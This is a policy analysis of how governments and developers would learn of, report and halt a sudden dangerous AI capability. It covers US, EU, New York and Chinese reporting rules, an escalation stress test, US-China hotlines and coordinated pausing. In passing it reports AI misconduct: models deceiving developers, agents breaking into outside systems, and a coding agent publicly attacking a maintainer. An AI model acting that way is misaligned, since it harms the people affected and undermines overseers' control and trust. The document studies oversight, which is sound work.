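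Only the deception clause applies before anyone has suffered harm. The model in the Monday case broke into a replica, and it deceived nobody because it did what the testers told it to do. The developer therefore has no critical safety incident to report. This is odd, because the legislature itself found that timely reporting lets the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

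SB 53 also has a slower reporting requirement that might reveal the result. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the last summary went out on the Friday before the test, the office could wait about thirteen weeks for the next one. That summary might also omit the result, because it covers risk from internal use and the developer might decide that an ability to attack power grids is mainly a risk after release. In that case, the public would learn of it from the risk assessments that the developer must summarize when it releases the model. SB 53 also provides for reports by certain employees, so a worried tester might report the result sooner.

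New York's RAISE Act is nearly the same as California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or has facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. Developers also send summaries on internal use every three months, unless New York agrees to a different schedule. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed these amendments in March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

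One of the EU's two sets of rules, Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category based on how people use a system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. The law firm Freshfields gives the general deadline as 15 days, shortened to two in urgent cases, and The Art of Service's compliance guide, *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*, adds a ten-day deadline for deaths. Gomez and colleagues read the act as requiring harm to have occurred in every category of serious incident, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The warning is therefore early only in that authorities might learn from one accident in time to prevent another.

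The code of practice is more relevant to Monday because it covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories have two days to report when they know or reasonably suspect that a model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, adds that signatories must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

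In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee issued guidelines on emergency response for generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. These incidents include model tampering, backdoors and cyberattacks that use AI. The guidelines also recommend automated real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the guidelines but doesn't mention a deadline for reporting incidents or an office that receives the reports.

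| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Ability found before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities or the EU AI Office | No |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | 2, 5 or 15 days for the harms described above | EU AI Office | Not as an incident; developers forecast future risk levels |
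| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Only if the model deceives its developer; otherwise perhaps in a summary on internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same four kinds | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | As in California |
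| China, emergency guidelines | Ten categories of incident at four levels of severity | None named in the paper | None named in the paper | Unclear |

American and European rules require a developer to report within days that a model has gained a dangerous ability only if the model has also deceived its developer or somebody has come to harm. The code of practice comes closest to requiring an advance warning. Signatories define levels of risk by what models can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might develop models beyond the highest level. Authorities could use a good forecast to prepare, but a sudden capability jump is a case in which the forecast was wrong or nobody made one.

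Suppose the break-in had been a reportable incident and the developer had known this on Monday. A 24-hour deadline would expire on Tuesday, the EU code's two days on Wednesday, New York's 72 hours on Thursday and the code's five days on Saturday. California's 15 days would expire on the Tuesday of the third week. Developers can report sooner, and a frightened one probably would. But only the 24-hour, two-day and 72-hour deadlines would force a reluctant developer to report before Friday.

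The report would then need to reach other authorities. California's emergency office can choose to pass reports to the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. New York's financial regulator may also share reports at its discretion. Neither state has to tell the federal government, the European Union or China.

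The federal government has less to offer than one might expect. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that the White House's accord with developers on superintelligence commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadline. Bills on incident reporting and the oversight of advanced models have stalled in Congress. A presidential working group, the Super Intelligence Force, is developing ways to report breaches, hacking and other incidents to the government, but it isn't a regulator. For now, the quickest federal route for reporting Monday's result is probably a voluntary call to CAISSI.

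### The stress test by Gomez and colleagues

Reporting duties are useful only if the people applying them recognize a serious case. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at a governance taskforce run by the organization Arcadia Impact, built a set of escalation thresholds and tried it on real incidents. They began with 27 possible considerations from AI regulation and from fields such as finance and public health, and reduced them to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

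1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Do existing rules exclude this type of case, as they often do for military uses?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did model weights leak, or did a developer lose control? Any of these means immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, the assessor treats them as a cluster.
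5. Has recognized harm occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate", which means governments need to coordinate internationally, "alert", which means they should share information or offer support, and "discard", which means no international response is necessary. The team worked through ten incidents, asking which criterion would have triggered a response and what evidence would have been available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

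| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualized images of people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
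| About 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
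| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news and media | Escalate |
| A Russian network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation for AI developers to train on | Escalate |

The criteria worked best when a serious event had a clear beginning and an identifiable AI contribution, as in the espionage case, and less well when harm accumulated over time. One Grok image might rate Level 2 or 3, so the assessors had to group the images before the case looked severe. The paper's account of the results is a little puzzling. It reports that grouping let both the Grok and the ChatGPT cases escalate on severity, but also that neither reached Level 4 in any single category of harm when the team applied its quantified scale. The team evidently thought both cases were serious enough to escalate, although the scale alone would not have shown this.

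Gomez and colleagues identify four design faults in current rules. The most important for a capability jump is that the rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger is visible beforehand. They argue that a warning should go out before harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the source of the danger and its effects. International health rules already work this way for a short list of diseases, such as smallpox, that governments must always report.

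Another fault is that the AI laws assess incidents one at a time, whereas DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, makes firms combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Some of the AI laws' thresholds are also hard to apply, because a developer can't easily tell from its own data whether a model has infringed any relevant fundamental right. California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but a breach that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm could fall below both. DORA's thresholds are more moderate and include 100,000 affected clients, a disruption longer than 24 hours and losses above €100,000.

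Finally, the rules are designed for separate events, but some harms are continuous. Emotional dependence on chatbots, for example, has no start date and no point when a company can declare it resolved. For these harms, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers first agree on categories, then monitor them continuously and report unusual changes from a baseline. That would do little about the break-in, which was a single event at a particular hour on Monday.

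The stress test provides only modest evidence. The people who designed the criteria also chose the incidents, applied the criteria and judged whether the outcomes were right. They had no independent standard to compare against, so "correctly escalated" roughly means that the outcome matched their own view. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently and that ten incidents can't represent every risk, and they recommend exercises with a wider range of participants. Their criticisms of the laws are more reliable than the test results because anyone can check them against the legal texts as they stood in April 2026.

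None of the ten incidents involved a developer finding a dangerous ability in its own tests. Monday's result would probably not meet the proposed criteria for escalation. An ability to attack a power grid is not on the list for immediate escalation, and Gomez and colleagues say that escalation is considered when a danger appears in production use, after red teaming and internal evaluations. An assessor might count the break-in as a near miss and issue an alert, but that would stretch the term, because nothing was about to go wrong in the test. Another problem, seen in the ricin case, is that the assessor has to decide whether AI was a cause before asking whether the incident involved a weapon, so the assessor can exclude a possible mass-casualty plot because there is still little evidence about AI's role.

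### The NIST workshop and sharing among developers

American officials are still working out how to define an AI incident. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on the subject with developers, cybersecurity firms, researchers and an official from Japan's safety institute. The administration's AI Action Plan had asked NIST to help include AI in the standards and technical capabilities of emergency response teams. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes two categories. In a cybersecurity incident, someone attacks an AI system, for example by stealing the model. In an AI-induced incident, the development, use or malfunction of a system has "caused harm".

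A dangerous ability that appears in a laboratory fits neither category, because nobody has attacked the model and it hasn't hurt anyone. These were working definitions on slides, not settled policy. But NIST plans to start by updating its guidance on cybersecurity incidents and writing recommendations on misuse and malfunction. If it keeps these definitions, responders will have instructions for what to do after a model causes a blackout, but none for what to do when a laboratory finds that a model could cause one.

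Developers have a private channel that does cover capabilities themselves. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives offensive cyberattacks as an example of a capability of concern, so Monday's result would fit. The participating members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may use the shared information only for safety and security, such as designing tests or improving safeguards. The Forum has set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

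This could partly solve the problem of warning rivals without teaching them how to reproduce the ability. Each company could look for the same ability in its own models by Wednesday. But sharing is voluntary, xAI and the Chinese developers don't participate, and in May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. The Forum told the NIST workshop that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have shared information covered by the agreement. The examples include collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, but they don't make clear whether any company has ever warned its competitors about a new dangerous ability.

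The Forum and Gomez's team disagree about how much reporting the law should require. Gomez and colleagues favor mandatory reporting because the companies with the evidence have little reason to volunteer it. The Forum prefers voluntary channels for early signs of danger. It argues that broad reporting duties would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal obligation. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to explain the cause before they have found it. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the worry about discouraging candor is reasonable.

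A narrow reporting duty might address most of that worry. SB 53 already requires large developers to define thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A legislature could require them to notify a named office within 72 hours of a model crossing one, briefly describing what the testers saw and explaining it later. Such notices would be rare, and the duty would not depend on anything a company had told the Forum. The main drawback is that developers write these thresholds themselves, so a company that disliked reporting could set them higher.

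## How governments would reach each other

Suppose the developer in the Monday case reports the break-in, although no law requires it to, and by Wednesday morning officials in Washington believe the result. Grid operators abroad now need a warning, and some of the developers most likely to reach the same result soon are in China. A call between safety institutes might be enough to warn London or Tokyo, since the institutes' staff already know each other through the Network. American and Chinese officials have no similar relationship, so a warning to Beijing depends on whether someone set up a line of communication beforehand.

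### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is a standing line that one government can use to warn another about a serious AI event. The equipment is easy to install, but agreeing on who uses it and when is harder.

Each government needs a named contact. Many Chinese agencies share oversight of AI, so a caller who guessed the wrong one could lose a day. The contact needs deputies, because 10 a.m. in Washington is 11 p.m. in Beijing in November. Whoever is on duty must be able to reach a specialist who understands a model test and an official who can act on the result.

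The two governments also need to agree on triggers, the thresholds at which the duty officer must call. Without them, officials in Washington would spend Wednesday debating whether to tell a rival what an American model can do. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely one was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research. Monday's break-in happened inside a replica and hurt nobody, so only Sisson's research category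 comes close to covering it.

Authentication, which means proving who sent a message, matters more now that software can imitate an official's voice. Codes or dedicated terminals can largely solve this problem, but they cannot prove that the message is true. To believe it, the receiving government would want evidence its engineers could check, such as logs or a description of the weakness. However, Chinese engineers might also learn how to attack a grid from a description detailed enough to convince them. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

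A modest duty to answer might require the receiving office to acknowledge a message within an hour, so that the sender knows somebody has read it, and to send a substantive reply within a day.

Finally, the governments need information to send over the line. Triolo pointed out that both would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. On Wednesday, the US government would have something to send only because this developer volunteered it.

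### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The United States and China began talking about AI risks well before they agreed on a communication line. On 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should discuss these risks. They also restored military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology, and they issued no joint statement. The two governments held no second round under Biden.

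In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first principle on military AI the two had endorsed together. Their statement set up no contacts between the governments, though, and covered a decision both presidents already wanted to keep for themselves.

Talks between the United States and China revived in 2026, after alarm over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and in Washington in September. After the second summit, on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next meeting in the dialogue was to take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear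 which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The Chinese foreign ministry described the agreement in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But it called the talks the China-US AI Dialogue, while the White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term. The difference mostly reflects Trump's preferred wording, but it suggests that the two governments may need some time to agree on what counts as an incident.

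The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American preparations, although his department does not test AI models. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a speech in which he said the two countries were still establishing the direct channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which might help with Monday's problem more than the channel would. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

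Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Later in the same interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation", which is much narrower. Either version would extend the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons, but no joint text showed which one the presidents had accepted. The White House had not yet published its own account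 of the meeting when a news aggregator's summary, HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, appeared.

The presidents did discuss AI in November, as promised. Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue between officials, so it is uncertain whether one took place. Neither appears to have announced that the line is working. Governments can open such lines without announcing them, but the public record up to 21 November suggests that the two sides had agreed to the line and not yet built it. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

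### The record of older hotlines

The line between Moscow and Washington is the usual model for an AI hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June, the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and the written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages every hour.

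The line's first serious use came in the Six-Day War of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft heading toward the area were going to investigate. Johnson was explaining a movement that the Soviets could have mistaken for an attack, and an AI channel would have to do something similar.

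| Requirement | Moscow-Washington line | US-China AI channel, 21 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts | Heads of government, with operators always on duty | Not public |
| Agreed triggers | None in 1963; from 1971, nuclear accidents and unexplained nuclear incidents | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| Authentication | Encrypted text on a dedicated circuit | Not public |
| Duty to answer | A duty to deliver messages promptly to the leader, but none to reply | Not public |
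| Domestic reporting | Military chains of command | No federal duty on US developers; Chinese guidelines for AI services |

The Moscow line shows that a channel can start with gaps. The two governments agreed to notify each other of dangerous nuclear accidents only in 1971, eight years after the line opened. Domestic reporting was easier for them than it would be with AI, because nuclear weapons belonged to the state and officers reported up a chain of command, whereas evidence of an AI capability jump starts inside a private company.

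China's record is more discouraging. The United States and China set up a presidential hotline in 1998. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot was killed, and the American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. For about twelve hours, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defense ministry declined and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

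In both cases Washington knew whom to call. Many American analysts think Beijing treats contact as a favor it can withdraw in protest, and worries that a dependable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near its coast. If so, better equipment won't help much. A Chinese official who received a warning about an American model might also wait for instructions before replying.

But Chinese officers have answered at other tense moments. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. Li may have taken both calls because Milley was offering reassurance, whereas in 2001 and 2023 each side was accusing the other of wrongdoing. A warning about an American model's new ability would be more like Milley's calls, at least if it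 arrived before anything went wrong.

### Summits as emergency instruments

If the line fails, leaders could in theory meet. Governments have met at AI summits in Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The gaps between opening days grew from 202 days to 265 and then 371. If a capability jump had happened on a random day between the first and last of these summits, the average wait for the next one would have been about 148 days. The series has no permanent secretariat and no procedure for calling an extra meeting.

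The signatories have changed from one AI summit to the next. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports 29 signatories to the Bletchley declaration and 11 at Seoul. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, but China did not sign at Seoul. In Paris in 2025, China signed, while the United States and Britain refused. Britain complained that the Paris text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment.

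The host government also sets the summit's agenda. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, discussions of risk in Paris were "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organizations used hotels around the city to present work on security threats. Even a summit held in the right week might therefore have no session for discussing the break-in.

Leaders can meet sooner outside the series if they are frightened enough, as the heads of the G20 countries did in November 2008 during the financial crisis. The G20 includes both the United States and China. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews (2026), though those meetings would also follow the ordinary diplomatic calendar.

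The newest United Nations bodies work even more slowly. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish an annual report on AI, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss it, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help governments agree beforehand on which abilities are dangerous, which would make triggers easier to write. Neither body has a role in issuing emergency warnings. The Security Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

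### The Paris call

The meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron held on 9 November 2026 is the best recent test of how quickly leaders can convene. About 50 people took part, most of them by video, including heads of state and government, company executives and researchers. It ended with a declaration on AI safety, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

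It is unclear how much notice the participants had. *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), in Intelligence Online, a French publication on the intelligence business, reported the invitations three days before the meeting, but Macron may have sent them much earlier. *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, traced the meeting to contacts between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, which left nearly five months to prepare a text. The meeting also coincided with the opening of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual event. Macron showed that video can bring a president, a treasury secretary and several rival chief executives into one conversation, but he did not have to arrange it within a working week, and nobody in the meeting had to decide whether to stop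 anything.

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom attended, as did representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Bessent represented the United States, which did not sign. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic-language news article, found no official EU representative on the list of participants, despite the EU's powers under the AI Act.

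Published lists of the declaration's signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists nine of each. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* names Japan as an endorser, but Stanciuc's list does not include it. The declaration remained open to new signatures, so some governments may have joined after the first count. None of the lists includes China, Google or Meta.

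The promise most relevant to an emergency is to strengthen early warning systems for "serious cyber and AI control incidents". According to ABC Color, the signatories will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments plan secure channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, and a worried tester could use one on Monday if it existed by then. Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities and known risks publicly, but a company could keep this promise even if it waited until the model's release to publish the break-in result.

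Libnanews points out that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. That is a fair criticism of the promises about shutting models down, which a company might want to break. Early warning needs less enforcement because a signatory usually loses little by sharing a warning. However, the signatories have not yet published a number to call when they need to warn one another.

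### Whether a thin channel is worth having

One argument for a thin channel is that accidents can look like attacks. The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not attacking. Such an intrusion is realistic, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into other organizations' systems, including an Australian government data portal. Even a basic line would let an American official call Beijing before the Chinese government decided whether it was under attack.

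Regular contact might also be useful in itself. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. If he is right, holding out for a treaty with precise triggers would be a mistake.

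A government can also use a warning to gain an advantage. Bessent said in the November interview carried by AsiaOne that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. If Washington then warned that a certain training method was dangerous and asked Chinese developers to stop using it, Beijing might reasonably suspect a trick, because a competitor would make the same request as an honest government.

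A call should change the listener's mind less if a liar could easily make the same call. Suppose AI agents from the United States disrupt a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials think there is a 40 percent chance that the US government did it deliberately. They believe the Americans would call to explain a real accident with probability 0.9, and would call to claim an accident after a deliberate attack with probability 0.8. By Bayes' rule, a call lowers their estimate of a deliberate attack only to 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9), or about 37 percent. If the explanation had to come with records that an attacker could fake convincingly only 20 percent of the time, replacing 0.8 with 0.2 would lower the estimate to about 13 percent.

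| Probability of a deliberate attack, in Beijing's view | After an explanation | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| A statement is enough | 37% | 57% |
| The explanation must include records that are hard to fake | 13% | 84% |

(The inputs are invented. In the second row, silence includes a call without convincing records.)

The right-hand column shows the less obvious danger. Without a line, Beijing would learn little from American silence, and its estimate would stay near 40 percent. Once a line exists and officials expect the other side to use it, they may take silence as a sign of guilt, especially if they believe the line works well. If the American office were unstaffed on a Saturday, or if the developer had not yet told Washington about its agents, Chinese officials could draw a dangerously wrong conclusion. American officials could make the same mistake if their calls went unanswered,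 as happened in 2001.

Routine use would reduce this risk with little effort. Operators on the Moscow line sent each other test messages every hour for decades, so each side knew that the other's machine was working and staffed. An AI channel could carry a daily test and a weekly exchange about minor incidents. If the other office was closed, officials would then learn this from an unanswered test on an ordinary day, rather than during an emergency.

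## Who can order a halt and make it hold

An official who receives a warning still needs a way to act on it. In the Monday case, the developer's chief executive can switch the model off. A government may be able to order the company to do so, depending on the country and on what has to stop. The data center's operator can cut off the machines.

### The developer's own decision

No one can act faster than the developer, because it controls the accounts, the machines and the weights. To halt training, engineers save the unfinished model and stop the job, and the main downside is idle chips. Halting internal use takes more care, because after three weeks the model may be running in dozens of the company's own tools, and someone has to know where they all are. California's expert panel recently recommended requiring developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down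 in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

It is harder to say whether a company will stop while its rivals carry on. Anthropic once made an unusually clear pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the new policy makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by rivals.

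There is a reasonable case for the change, because if only careful developers stop, a careless one will soon have the most capable model. But the old pledge would have worked on Monday night, when the chief executive knew nothing about other companies' models, while the new policy calls for evidence about rivals that nobody could collect by Friday. Mengesha's team goes further, arguing that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the cost of stopping alone. That claim is too strong, because developers paused some of their work in 2026 without waiting for everyone else.

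Discussion of a collective slowdown nonetheless grew during the year. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" was published in July, and in September several industry leaders endorsed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A company that sincerely supports a collective slowdown may still refuse to slow down before its competitors do.

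### Pausing together

Developers could escape this by promising in advance to stop together. The researchers Alaga and Schuett have proposed a scheme of this kind, called coordinated pausing. Worked out for the Monday case, such a promise might operate like this:

1. Before any emergency, the developers choose a test for attacks on power grids, a score that counts as dangerous, and the activities that stop when a model reaches it.
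2. On Monday, one company's model reaches the score. The company halts internal use of that model and the training of its successor.
3. On Tuesday, it tells the other developers and gives them the test, but not the method that produced the ability.
4. The others halt training of comparable models and run the test on the models they already have.
5. The companies develop safeguards, an outside evaluator repeats the test, and everyone resumes on the same day.

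The common restart date matters because whoever resumes first gains an advantage. It also gives companies a reason to cheat in the last few days beforehand, when one could restart a training run and claim it was only testing safeguards.

An agreement among competitors to stop making or selling something looks like a cartel. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU treaties contain a similar ban. A safety motive may not be enough of a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

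A court might treat a pause differently from a bidding ban because a pause would be temporary and could cover only models that reached the dangerous score. Each company could also receive the warning and decide for itself whether to stop, which is much safer legally than a promise to stop. But the companies would then lose most of the assurance that made the promise attractive.

Governments can protect an agreement among companies from antitrust claims, although usually not within a week. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American antitrust agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint projects within seven days. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and give participants a defense against antitrust claims. The procedure involves public notice and official findings, so the agreement would have to exist before the emergency.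 A binding government order would avoid the problem, because companies that separately obey the same order are not conspiring.

### What governments can order today

The developer in the Monday case is based in the United States, which has no federal law that plainly lets an official halt the training or internal use of an AI model. The president has emergency powers over foreign threats, and the Commerce Department controls exports, but Congress wrote the laws behind these powers mainly for things that cross borders. Using them to shut down a model that an American company runs in the United States would invite an immediate lawsuit.

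Federal policy on new models has instead relied on developers' consent. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give agencies access to certain models for up to 30 days before broader release. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) explains that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. If an agency found the grid ability on the tenth day, it could ask the company to postpone the release, but the company could decline.

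The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from 29 September, also leaves the decision with developers. As reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it is a voluntary agreement. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

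- technical controls and monitoring during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the government appoints no common auditor and the document specifies no single testing method. None of the four layers requires a company to stop a model. Still, the board committee might be useful on Monday if the chief executive hesitated, because the testers would have someone higher up to tell.

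On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to deliver its findings, and that it will consider how the government could respond better to incidents under existing authorities. It coordinates agencies and has no power to order a shutdown. One of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. He could perhaps tell developers quickly and informally whether pausing together would break that law, but that would not stop a private competitor or a European regulator from suing.

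The government would also need technical advice it trusted before pressing a company to stop. CAISSI, the American safety institute, is the obvious source. But the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article put the center's annual budget at $10 million, even less than the $15 million in Delo's account.

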